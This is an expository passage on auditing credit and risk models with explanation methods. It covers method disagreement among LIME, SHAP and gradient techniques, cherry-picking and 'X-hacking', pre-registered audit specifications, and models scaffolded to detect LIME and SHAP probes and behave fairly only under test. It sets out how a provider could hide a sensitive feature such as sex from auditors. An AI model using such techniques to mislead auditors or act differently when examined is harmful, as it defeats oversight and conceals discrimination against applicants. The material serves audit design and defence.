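For a whole population, the auditor can count the applicants for whom at least one method puts the feature in the top three and at least one leaves it out. The bank can decide whether these applicants see the feature by choosing the method. How many it can hide the feature from depends on whether it may switch methods between applicants. Suppose each of three methods leaves sex out of the top three for a different third of the applicants. The bank can then hide sex from a third of them if it has to use the same method for everybody, and from all of them if it may switch.

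### How far six methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For methods that rely on sampling, they increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling noise can therefore explain little of the disagreement they found.

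One of their datasets covers 4,937 criminal defendants and has seven features, including race and sex. Their models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, had rated that risk as high or low. For a neural network, feature agreement on the top five was higher than most of the other measures. But any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random lists would average a feature agreement of 0.71, so a high figure is weak evidence that the methods agree. The rank correlations are more informative. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants, so the two methods tended to put those defendants' features in opposite orders.

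The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This may be because gradient times input multiplies by the feature's value and integrated gradients multiplies by its distance from a baseline, while the other two methods measure only how steeply the output changes. An auditor who compares only the plain gradient with SmoothGrad will therefore underestimate how much the provider can change the attributions by choosing a different method.

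The methods disagreed at least as much on the German credit data, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features, as on COMPAS. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complexity makes disagreement worse, but the evidence is mixed. When they added datasets with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and Kernel SHAP disagreed more with the other methods on the largest dataset.

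Disagreement was worse for text. For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. For an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments of each picture, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the units being scored, but the methods differed too, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

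Agreement also depends on how strictly one measures it. When Krishna and colleagues softened rank agreement to give partial credit if two methods ranked a feature in close positions, agreement on COMPAS rose. A provider who wants to show that the methods broadly agree can therefore choose the measure as well as the method. The results show that large disagreements are common, but they are averages over all features, so they don't show how often a provider could have kept race or sex out of the top few.

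### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and asked which they would rely on. Thirteen were academics, 12 worked in industry, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers had selected cases with strong disagreement.

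When explanations conflicted, the participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Relying on intuition in an audit is risky because someone who expects a fair model will find an explanation without race in it more plausible. One participant noted that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of bias in the data. Participants chose this method least often, so experts who relied on their favourite methods could easily have missed this possible sign of bias.

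Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements between methods. Seven of the 14 settled these with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with better documentation. Five had no clear way to settle them, and two would compare the methods on a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, is the first two groups combined, or 12 of these 14 people.

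The sample is small, but it suggests that data scientists have no standard way to choose a method, so a dishonest provider's choice would not stand out. A bank that always reports SHAP because its staff know it best is doing what many honest data scientists do. The choice of method is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and the auditor learns more by measuring how much the choice changed the answer.

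### What a provider can vary

Goethals and colleagues describe three options: changing the method, changing its settings and rerunning a random method. Each leaves different traces. Changing the method gives the provider the most freedom. For instance, if a surrogate model reveals an awkward pattern, the provider can instead publish partial dependence plots, which show how the average output varies with one feature. But customers and auditors may notice if one applicant receives a chart of scores and the next receives a counterfactual.

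Changing the settings is harder to notice because the format stays the same. Besides LIME's settings, the provider can change how a counterfactual algorithm measures distance, whether a surrogate is a linear model or a decision tree, and how complex the surrogate may be. Rerunning a random method is even harder to notice, because the provider can truthfully report the same method and settings every time. Some counterfactual tools return several explanations at once, so the provider can choose one without rerunning the tool.

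Goethals and colleagues illustrate the first two options with an applicant the model rejected, taken from an Australian credit dataset. They refer to ten counterfactual algorithms but list results for nine, four of which are versions of one algorithm, NICE, with different objectives. The table shows which of the applicant's 14 fields each algorithm would change to get the loan approved.

| Algorithm | Fields changed | Which fields |
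|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE (few changes) | 4 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (small changes) | 5 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings, age |
| NICE (plausible person) | 7 | Residence time, employment time, savings, age, home status, occupation, housing expense |
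| NICE (no extra objective) | 8 | Residence time, employment time, savings, age, home status, occupation, housing expense, job status |
| WIT | 14 | Every field, including sex |
| GeCo | None | Found no explanation |

SEDC and DiCE each change a single field, but not the same one. Settings also affect the explanation: one of the four versions of NICE includes twice as many fields as another, and only three include age. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. This is literally true here, but sex appears only in WIT's explanation, which changes every field and moves the age field from 16 to 278.

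That answer doesn't show that sex influenced the refusal, because it also includes the change to the bank account, which was enough by itself according to SEDC. The seven explanations without sex don't show that the model ignores it either, because each algorithm stops once it finds a change that works. The example shows how easily a provider could leave sex out, but not whether the model used it. The auditor can find that out for this applicant by changing only the sex field.

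A single applicant could be unusual, so Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) ran 12 counterfactual methods on 40 datasets with two black-box models, producing over 192,000 explanations. The published version of their paper, *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, reports that a malicious user with several of these explanations to choose from can both exclude a particular feature and include one.

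Bob gave Alice an explanation that mentioned her income but not her gender. The disagreement rate depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm, so an auditor cannot apply a rate measured on one bank's data to another bank's.

### The chance that at least one method hides the feature

A provider may have a good chance of finding a convenient explanation even if every method usually reveals the sensitive feature. Suppose that each of six methods leaves the feature out of its top three for 20% of applicants. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one method leaves it out for a given applicant is

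$$1-(1-0.2)^6\approx 0.74$$

A provider that can choose the attribution method separately for each applicant could hide the feature from about three in four applicants, even though each method on its own reveals it to four in five.

The methods' misses are probably not independent, because the methods share much of their computation. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression, and all four gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' study start from the same gradient. Some applicants may also be difficult for every method. If the six methods form three pairs whose members always miss the same people, the probability falls to $1-0.8^3\approx0.49$. If all six miss the same people, it is only 0.2, and the provider gains nothing by switching. If the methods tend to miss different people, the probability is higher than 0.74 and can reach 1, since six groups of 20% are enough to cover everybody. Because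 the same miss rate is compatible with any probability from 0.2 to 1, the auditor has to run the methods on real applicants and count those whom at least one method misses.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption for reruns of one random method, because every seed gives a fresh draw. If a single run of LIME has a 20% chance of leaving sex out of the explanation for a particular applicant, ten runs give the provider an 89% chance of at least one explanation without it. The auditor can limit this by requiring a larger sample of altered copies. The scores then vary less between runs, and a feature that clearly belongs in the top three will appear there in nearly every run. A larger sample doesn't limit the provider's other two options, because two methods can give different answers even when each is consistent across runs.

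### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can predict about equally well, which is often called the Rashomon effect. A provider who trains the model can therefore also train many candidates, look at the explanation of each, and keep an accurate one whose explanation looks good. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only those with a statistically significant result.

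In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On each, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, with default settings and noted which feature had the highest average absolute SHAP score. They then ran a standard automated model-building tool for an hour, optimizing only for accuracy, and counted how many of the models that beat the random forest did not have its top feature among their own top three.

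In about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models pushed the feature out of the top three, while in a similar share almost all of them did. A provider with data of the second kind could end up with a flattering explanation by accident, so an auditor could not infer intent from it.

A feature's apparent effect may change between models even if the feature stays near the top of the ranking. In data on heart disease, the three most important features mostly kept their importance. But in some models more accurate than the random forest, height appeared to lower the risk, while in the random forest and other models it appeared to raise the risk or have no effect. The auditor should therefore compare the direction of the scores between models as well as their size.

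Sharma and colleagues next searched for models that had both high accuracy and low SHAP scores. For 15 of the 23 datasets, this directed search found a model within an hour that was at least as accurate as the random forest and in which the original top feature fell outside the top three. The search took less than six minutes for 14 of these datasets and 55 minutes for the German credit data.

They also ran 12-hour searches on the top four features of every dataset, 92 features in all. For 20 of them, neither the directed search nor a random one found a suitable model. Some features are therefore hard to hide, but a provider needs little time or expertise to find the ones that aren't.

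These figures do not directly measure fairwashing. The target was whichever feature mattered most, which was not necessarily a sensitive one. An untuned random forest is also a modest standard of accuracy. The SHAP scores came from only 100 test records and 50 reference records, so sampling error may have caused some of the changes in rank. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used the technique in practice.

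Their simulations suggest that a sensitive feature is especially easy to hide when it has good proxies. When two features carried much the same information, a provider could move SHAP credit from one to the other without making the model less accurate. This effect weakened as noise made the features less alike. When all features are independent, a provider cannot shift the scores without changing the model's accuracy.

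For example, suppose that in the invented town from the previous section, group $A$ and postcode $Z$ each predict repayment correctly for 80% of people. A bank can then use either one as its prediction with the same accuracy. Switching from $A$ to $Z$ lowers the marginal SHAP score of $A$ from 0.5 to 0 for a person with $A=1$ and $Z=1$, but it lowers the demographic parity gap only from 1 to 0.8.

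This differs from choosing among methods because the bank has changed its model. If it deploys the postcode model, the score of zero is correct, but the bank now uses a proxy instead of the attribute itself. If it shows the auditor the explanation of the postcode model while the other model makes the decisions, the explanation is false.

Models that make the same decision can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares four types of model built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It keeps only the test records on which all five models make the same prediction, about 68% of the total. For each of these 9,351 records, it calculates the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of all ten pairs of models, which gives 93,510 comparisons.

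The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18%. The share below 0.5 varied from about 12% on a banknote dataset with four features to about 61% on a text dataset with 856, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular case. On 20 of the datasets, 77% of pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features, although only 8% had none in common.

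Thackshanaramana B studied models that predict whether a person in the Adult dataset, which comes from the American census, has a high income. For 200 people who got the same prediction from XGBoost and logistic regression, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only XGBoost's list would not see sex on it. She would still have to treat relationship as a possible proxy for sex, because its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many married people.

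Thackshanaramana B argues that the type of model is the main cause of the disagreement. Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. A plausible explanation is that a tree model can make the effect of one feature depend on another, which affects the SHAP scores. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on its own value and coefficient, as in the bank example in the first section.

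However, the evidence for the size of the effect is weaker than it looks, because the study used one version of SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model type. When the study applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the difference between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana B attributes the smaller difference to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the change of SHAP version may also have contributed.

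A second experiment was meant to rule out differences in training. On identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so both runs may well have produced the same model. Neural networks also fit the theory poorly. In 34% of comparisons between two neural networks, the correlation was below 0.5, close to the rate across the whole main study. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges this as a limitation.

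There is still good evidence that identical predictions do not guarantee similar explanations. Random error in the SHAP estimates cannot account for the differences between explanations, since repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on one model had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models.

Thackshanaramana B proposes a reliability score for each prediction, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations of all pairs of models that agree on the prediction. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89% of the time when the four models' score was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as this test, so they may work less well on other data.

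The score is useful to someone who wants a typical explanation, but because it is an average, it has the same weakness in an audit as average feature agreement. Suppose four of five models rank the features identically and the fifth has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. Six of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 1 and four have 0.3, so the score is 0.72 and the explanation counts as reliable. If only the fifth model ranks sex last, a provider who wants to hide the role of sex will choose that model. An auditor can find this only by getting the other models, or the data to train comparable ones, and checking where each one ranks sex.

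## Fixing the method before anyone sees the results

A provider can exploit the differences between methods, seeds and models only if it sees the results before committing to a choice. An auditor can prevent this by making the provider commit to an explanation specification in advance. Without that commitment, cherry-picking is hard even to define, because nobody has settled which explanation the provider should have reported.

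### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues, who invented Bob and Alice, start from the models $\mathcal{F}$ and the explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ that the specification allows. Running every method on every model for an input $x$ gives the set of admissible explanations:

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

A utility function $u(x,e)$ then scores each explanation $e$, for example by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks any ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it belongs to the set but does not rank first. A randomized method counts as a separate method for each seed, so that every run has a definite result.

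Under this definition, a provider that reports the second-ranked explanation has cherry-picked whatever its motive, even if it did so by mistake. Reporting the top-ranked explanation does not count as cherry-picking, even when the specification is badly designed. The definition assumes that the specification is sound and that whoever wrote it did so without regard to the results.

A loan example shows how much depends on that assumption. A bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Any one of five changes to her file would have got her the loan.

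| Explanation | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Fields changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change as few fields as possible, explanation 1, which mentions gender, ranks first. A bank that doesn't want to mention gender would rather send explanation 2 or 3. After looking at the list, it can announce that its rule was to pick the smallest overall distance. It rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the six records (the applicant's own and the five alternatives), and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance is then $\sqrt{0.3^2+1^2}\approx1.044$ for explanation 1 and $\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2+0.2^2}\approx1.025$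 for explanation 3. Explanation 3 now ranks first, and the bank can claim that it followed its rule.

Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The provider leaves out the rule it really used, or the runs it discarded, and discloses a respectable substitute. Distance is a standard criterion and the bank calculated it correctly, but the result also depends on the scaling. If the bank had divided income by a range of €200,000 and age by a range of 50 years, explanation 1 would have come first again. A specification of only "smallest distance" therefore still lets the bank choose the scaling.

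### From counterfactuals to attributions

The study covers only counterfactual explanations, but its set of admissible explanations extends easily to attributions. The set would then contain every SHAP or LIME result that the permitted models, settings and seeds can produce.

The utility function is harder to transfer from counterfactuals to attributions. Counterfactual tools look for a small change that reverses the decision, so their results are customarily ranked by the size of the change, and anyone who can query the model can confirm the reversal. Attributions have no equivalent check, and analysts do not normally generate several and rank them. A specification can solve this by allowing exactly one model, method, set of reference data and seed. Only one attribution is then admissible, so any other counts as cherry-picked and no ranking is needed. Alternatively, the specification can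 allow several attributions and rank them by faithfulness, meaning how accurately each reflects the model's behaviour, but that requires a way to measure faithfulness.

LIME and Kernel SHAP scores converge as the sample grows, and gradient methods such as integrated gradients have no random element. Hinns and colleagues instead used the random mode of DiCE, which doesn't converge. It replaces one feature with a random value from the training data, then two, and so on, until a change reverses the decision. Their figures therefore probably overstate how much a provider could gain by rerunning a carefully sampled attribution. Omittance applies fully to attributions, since a bank can choose its reference data after seeing the SHAP scores as easily as it can choose a distance measure.

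### What an auditor can detect with different access

With full procedural access, the auditor has the code, data, models, utility function and seeds, but she has only the provider's stated specification, which may not be the one it followed. In an experiment on the Adult census data, Bob, the provider, runs DiCE with ten seeds on a single random forest and secretly prefers explanations that leave sex, relationship and marital status unchanged. When he claims to have picked the explanation with the smallest distance, Alice, the auditor, reruns the ten seeds and finds that he often did not. When he claims to have picked the one with the fewest changes, she finds no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100.

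The second claim is harder to disprove because the number of changed fields is a whole number, so ties are common. In the other 92 cases, Bob's choice was first or tied for first. If 8% is the true rate, ten randomly chosen cases will all show no violation with probability $0.92^{10}\approx0.43$. Alice would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching him at least once, and 299 if he broke his stated rule for only one applicant in a hundred. She should therefore fix the number of cases in advance and draw them herself. She also has reason to reject any specification that produces many ties, unless it includes a rule for breaking them.

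An auditor with partial access lacks something, such as the seeds, or the model itself when she can only query it. She can't tell from the quality of the explanations in one run whether the provider kept sensitive features out of the search. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the seeds of the model and of DiCE, 50 of each, and running every version twice, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed. They compared the average number of changed features over the same 500 people. The restriction usually made the explanations slightly worse, but in 25 of the 100 pairs the restricted search changed fewer features. Results differed more between DiCE's other search modes than between seeds of the random mode.

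That experiment covered only quality measures. An auditor who can run the tool on the model can do a simpler test by counting how often the sensitive features appear. Suppose an unrestricted search changes at least one of them for 10% of applicants. The chance that 50 honest explanations would all leave them out is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The count would expose a blanket ban on sensitive features, but not a provider who drops them only for the few applicants likely to sue.

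An auditor who has only the explanations, for instance because refused applicants pooled their letters, can prove almost nothing. Hinns and colleagues show that if the models, methods and utility are unrestricted, any explanation could be the top-ranked one. Knowing the type of model helps a little, though few providers will contradict themselves as plainly as the bank in their hypothetical example. Under that bank's rule, an income above €50,000 gets applicants of one gender a loan and applicants of the other a refusal. Its letters would therefore advise some people to earn more and others to earn less. If the bank claimed to use a linear model, the auditor would know the claim was false, because extra income moves everybody's score in the same direction in a linear model.

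### Why a reproducible result is not enough

Suppose a bank says it used Kernel SHAP with seed 17, and the auditor reruns it and gets identical scores. She now knows that the bank didn't make the scores up, but not whether it tried seeds 1 to 16 first, because the submitted run contains no record of discarded ones. The bank could also have tried and discarded other settings, reference data or candidate models.

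The auditor can rerun the method with a hundred different seeds. If sex ranks among the top three features in 95 of those runs but not in the bank's explanation, that explanation is unrepresentative, whatever the bank's reasons for choosing it. But she can vary only the choices she thinks of, and a log meant to record every run will miss any that the bank did on another computer. Hinns and colleagues conclude that safeguards should limit the provider's choices beforehand instead of relying on detection afterwards.

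### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is a specification that a whole sector agrees on. Hinns and colleagues suggest that banking, for example, could standardise its model types, explanation methods, utility functions and reporting. Goethals and colleagues want the people affected by the decisions to have a say, and they doubt that any one method is best everywhere. Agreement takes time, and a bank that has already trained its model can privately try every method under discussion, then argue for the one that makes its model look best. To prevent this, either the standard has to come from outside, or some of its details have to stay undecided until the bank has handed over a model that it can no longer change.

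Setting the seeds by rule takes much less work. Hinns and colleagues propose that providers declare a set of seeds in advance or aggregate the results over several. A seed the provider picks offers little protection, because the provider can test it first. Using the digits of a public lottery drawn after the handover would be safer. Hinns and colleagues also ask providers to state the computing budget in iterations instead of minutes, because a faster machine can run more iterations in the same time. Neither rule restricts the choice of method or reference data.

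Requiring the provider to report several methods does more to reduce its chances of hiding a sensitive feature. In the earlier example, each of six methods missed the feature for 20% of applicants, and a provider free to choose among them could hide it from about 74% if the misses were independent. If the provider has to report all six, the feature stays hidden only when every method misses it. That happens for about 0.006% of applicants if the misses are independent, or 20% if the methods all miss the same people. However, somebody has to interpret six lists, and a refused customer may not know what to do with them. Six methods also give six chances of a false alarm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features, treat absent features alike and have enough samples, then treating only the remaining differences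 as real disagreement.

An auditor could instead draw the methods at random after the handover. Suppose a bank has trained its model so that four of six methods hide the role of sex. If the auditor draws two methods, the chance that both hide it is $\tfrac46\times\tfrac35=0.4$, and if she draws three, the chance that all three do is 0.2. Hinns and colleagues did not test this remedy, and the calculation overstates its benefit if several of the six methods are near-duplicates. The auditor also needs enough access to run whichever methods she draws, and her results will be hard to compare with last year's if the draw was different.

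*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) studies how to combine several attributions into one. The combined list doesn't depend on any one method, but it can hide effects. If one method gives sex a score of −10 and another gives it +10, the average is zero, although both methods found an effect. The result also depends on the weights. In the earlier example where three methods ranked sex third, fifth and first, equal weights give it an average rank of 3, while a weight of 80% on the method that ranked it fifth and 10% on each of the others gives 4.4. An auditor who accepts a combined attribution should fix the weights in advance and still ask for the separate lists.

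The most radical proposal is to do without after-the-fact explanations. Hinns and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rudin, who calls for models that people can read directly wherever the stakes are high. If the bank uses a short, readable scorecard, the scorecard itself explains the decisions, so there is no explanation method to choose. The usual objection is that black boxes predict better on complicated data, but the difference may be small in retail banking, where, as Hinns and colleagues note, linear scorecards have long been standard. A readable model can still discriminate through a postcode, and a bank can still pick the most presentable of several equally accurate scorecards. But the bank then has to use that scorecard to make its decisions, and the auditor must verify that it does. Goethals and colleagues, who also favour such models for high-stakes decisions, saw no manipulation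 problem with them but left the question to future research.

### When a fixed method is gamed or unsuitable

A provider who knows the method in advance can build a model to defeat it, or train many models and keep one that looks fairer under that method than it is. To make this harder, the auditor can publish the general rules but keep some details unpredictable. For example, the bank may know that the auditor will use SHAP and one other method, but not which other method, which applicants or which reference records. Some models can still mislead several methods at once, and the unpredictability means that honest banks cannot be sure beforehand that they will pass.

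A method fixed in advance may also be wrong for the case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using baseline Shapley to choose the reasons. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in risk among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares.

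Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the bank has recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

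Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing. This rule therefore gives neither factor any credit, while baseline Shapley splits the penalty between them. Since each calculation can show what the other misses, a specification could require both. It could also let the bank depart from the standard method if it gives a written reason before running the case and reports the standard result as well. Without these conditions, the bank could cherry-pick results by calling the standard method unsuitable for a case.

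Some choices are easier to make once the purpose is clear. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice should compare the applicant with someone just above the approval threshold, because she wants to know where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature. For an audit of sex discrimination, it matters more that the reference data include both sexes. A bank may therefore need one specification for its notices to applicants and another for its auditor.

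### Choosing by a faithfulness score

If the provider can run any method and the auditor accepts whichever explanation is most faithful to the model, the result depends on how faithfulness is scored. There are many faithfulness scores, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for several of them, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are easy to calculate by hand. Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when it is given only the features that the explanation names, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those features are removed, and a larger fall is better.

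A hypothetical bank adds 60 points towards refusal if an applicant has high debts, missed payments or both, and 30 more if the applicant is a woman. A woman with both gets 90 points. The bank can send her a one-word explanation, either "debts" or "sex".

| Explanation | Points with only this feature | Loss (sufficiency) | Points without this feature | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
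| Debts | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Sex | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The explanation "debts" scores higher on sufficiency because debts alone account for most of the points. But "sex" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the debts changes nothing while the missed payments remain. If a bank that wants to hide the role of sex can choose the score, it can choose sufficiency and correctly say that "debts" is the more faithful explanation by that score.

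Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that such disagreement is common in practice. They applied three attribution methods, with four baselines each, to models trained on five tabular datasets and added random explanations as a control. They then ranked all of these by three scores, and the rankings showed little consensus. For PGI, they disturbed the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest and measured the change in the prediction. For ablation, they disturbed the features in order of rank and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. The third score, bottleneck distance, measures how much a set of explanations resembles the other sets.

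In a controlled test, the researchers took explanations known to be correct and shuffled a growing share of them among the records, so that those explanations belonged to the wrong person. Only the ablation score worsened steadily. Bottleneck distance barely distinguished between the sets until half the explanations were wrong, and PGI did not fall consistently. Bottleneck distance scores explanations by their resemblance to other explanations, whether or not they are correct, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge, so its failure is unsurprising. The disagreement between PGI and ablation is more troubling, since both work by disturbing the features that an explanation ranks highly.

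PGI also depends on its settings. For integrated gradients on a dataset of spam emails, the baseline with the best PGI was a sample from the opposite class for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. A provider could justify any of the three baselines by choosing $k$. With one way of disturbing the features, PGI ranked random numbers above the attributions computed with the median baseline.

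Studies of other kinds of data have found similar problems. For image models, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that scores with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike, so choosing a few related scores can bias the result while giving an impression of consensus. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated tests that each pass half the explanations.

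One response is to test the faithfulness scores themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. To measure this, researchers must already know which explanation is more faithful, so they compare real explanations with random ones. This test is too easy for an audit, because a cherry-picked attribution also comes from a real method and should score higher than a random one.

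Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to convey about the model, and that this should depend on how the explanation will be used. They don't conclude that some scores are right and others wrong. If the explanation is meant to convey that sex made no difference to the applicant's result, comprehensiveness is more relevant than sufficiency, because it measures the effect of removing the feature. An auditor who can remove the feature herself can check this without the provider's explanation. If she does use a faithfulness score, the specification should include the score and its settings, and the provider should not use it to choose what to report.

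### A specification an auditor could demand

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist that can serve as a starting point, though it is not an agreed standard. Its items are the model and output, the features, the reference data, the treatment of absent features, the sampling, the mathematical properties of the method, the seeds and computing budget, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses. In one worked example, an analyst uses an exact version of SHAP for tree models, with 1,000 reference records, to explain a credit-risk model with 14 features, and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

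A bank could try a dozen sets of reference data and still complete that checklist truthfully, because the checklist doesn't record the analyst's other attempts. The specification below also sets the order of events and who makes each choice. The bank first hands over its model with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file. If the file changes, the code almost certainly will too. Nobody draws the cases, reference records, second method or seeds until the bank has handed over both.

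| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Question | Does version 4 of the model use the recorded sex directly? |
| Model | Version 4, with its code and digital fingerprint |
| Output | The score in points, before the bank applies its pass mark |
| Features | Every field the model reads, without grouping, and with the sign of each attribution |
| Cases | 300 of last year's applicants, whom the auditor draws at random |
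| Main method | Marginal SHAP, exact for tree models; for other models, Kernel SHAP with a sample large enough for sex to keep its rank in 19 of 20 trial runs |
| Reference data | 1,000 applicants of both sexes, whom the auditor draws from all of last year's applications |
| Second method | One method that the auditor draws by lot from a published list, with settings that the list fixes |
| Seeds | The digits of a named public lottery, drawn after the handover |
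| Reporting | All results from both methods, with the rank and sign of sex in each case |
| Sanity check | Both methods again on a copy of the model with scrambled parameters; if the attributions barely change, they do not reflect what the model learned |
| Faithfulness score | Comprehensiveness for the top three features, with absent features filled in from the same reference data; nobody selects results by it |
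| Departures | A written reason before the bank runs the case, and the standard result alongside the alternative |
| Known weaknesses | Positive and negative effects of sex can cancel to a score of zero, and a low score does not rule out proxies |
| Direct check | The auditor changes only the recorded sex in the same 300 files and compares the change in points with the attributions |

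## Testing for models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

A specification fixes how the auditor runs LIME or SHAP, but not how the model responds to them. If the model is scaffolded, the auditor can follow the specification exactly and get an accurate explanation of a rule the bank never applies to customers. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running.

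### How a scaffolded model works

On tables of numbers, LIME can make its altered copies by adding random noise to every field, so a copy of a defendant's file might show 2.7 previous arrests. SHAP instead combines realistic values in unrealistic ways. In an example from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, SHAP replaces the price of a large house with prices from the whole dataset, which creates many large houses that cost very little.

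Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how conspicuous such records are. They took the COMPAS files of criminal defendants and LIME's altered copies of them, and compressed all the fields into two coordinates. Even on this crude map, the real and artificial records had clearly different distributions. A scaffolded model $e$ exploits the difference with a definition in two cases:

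$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless rule that ignores the sensitive feature. A detector inside the model chooses which rule to apply, and it sometimes chooses wrongly.

Suppose a bank's model decides real applications by sex alone, but artificial ones by a meaningless yes-or-no field. LIME fits its linear model to artificial copies of an application, so it attributes the decisions to the meaningless field and gives sex a score near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended reporting how closely LIME's linear model fits, but that measure would not reveal the problem here, because LIME calculates it on the same artificial copies.

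SHAP is harder to mislead completely. Some of the records it generates change only one or two of a person's values, replacing them with another person's. These records can look real enough that the model applies its biased rule to some of them, which affects the scores.

### How well the manipulation worked

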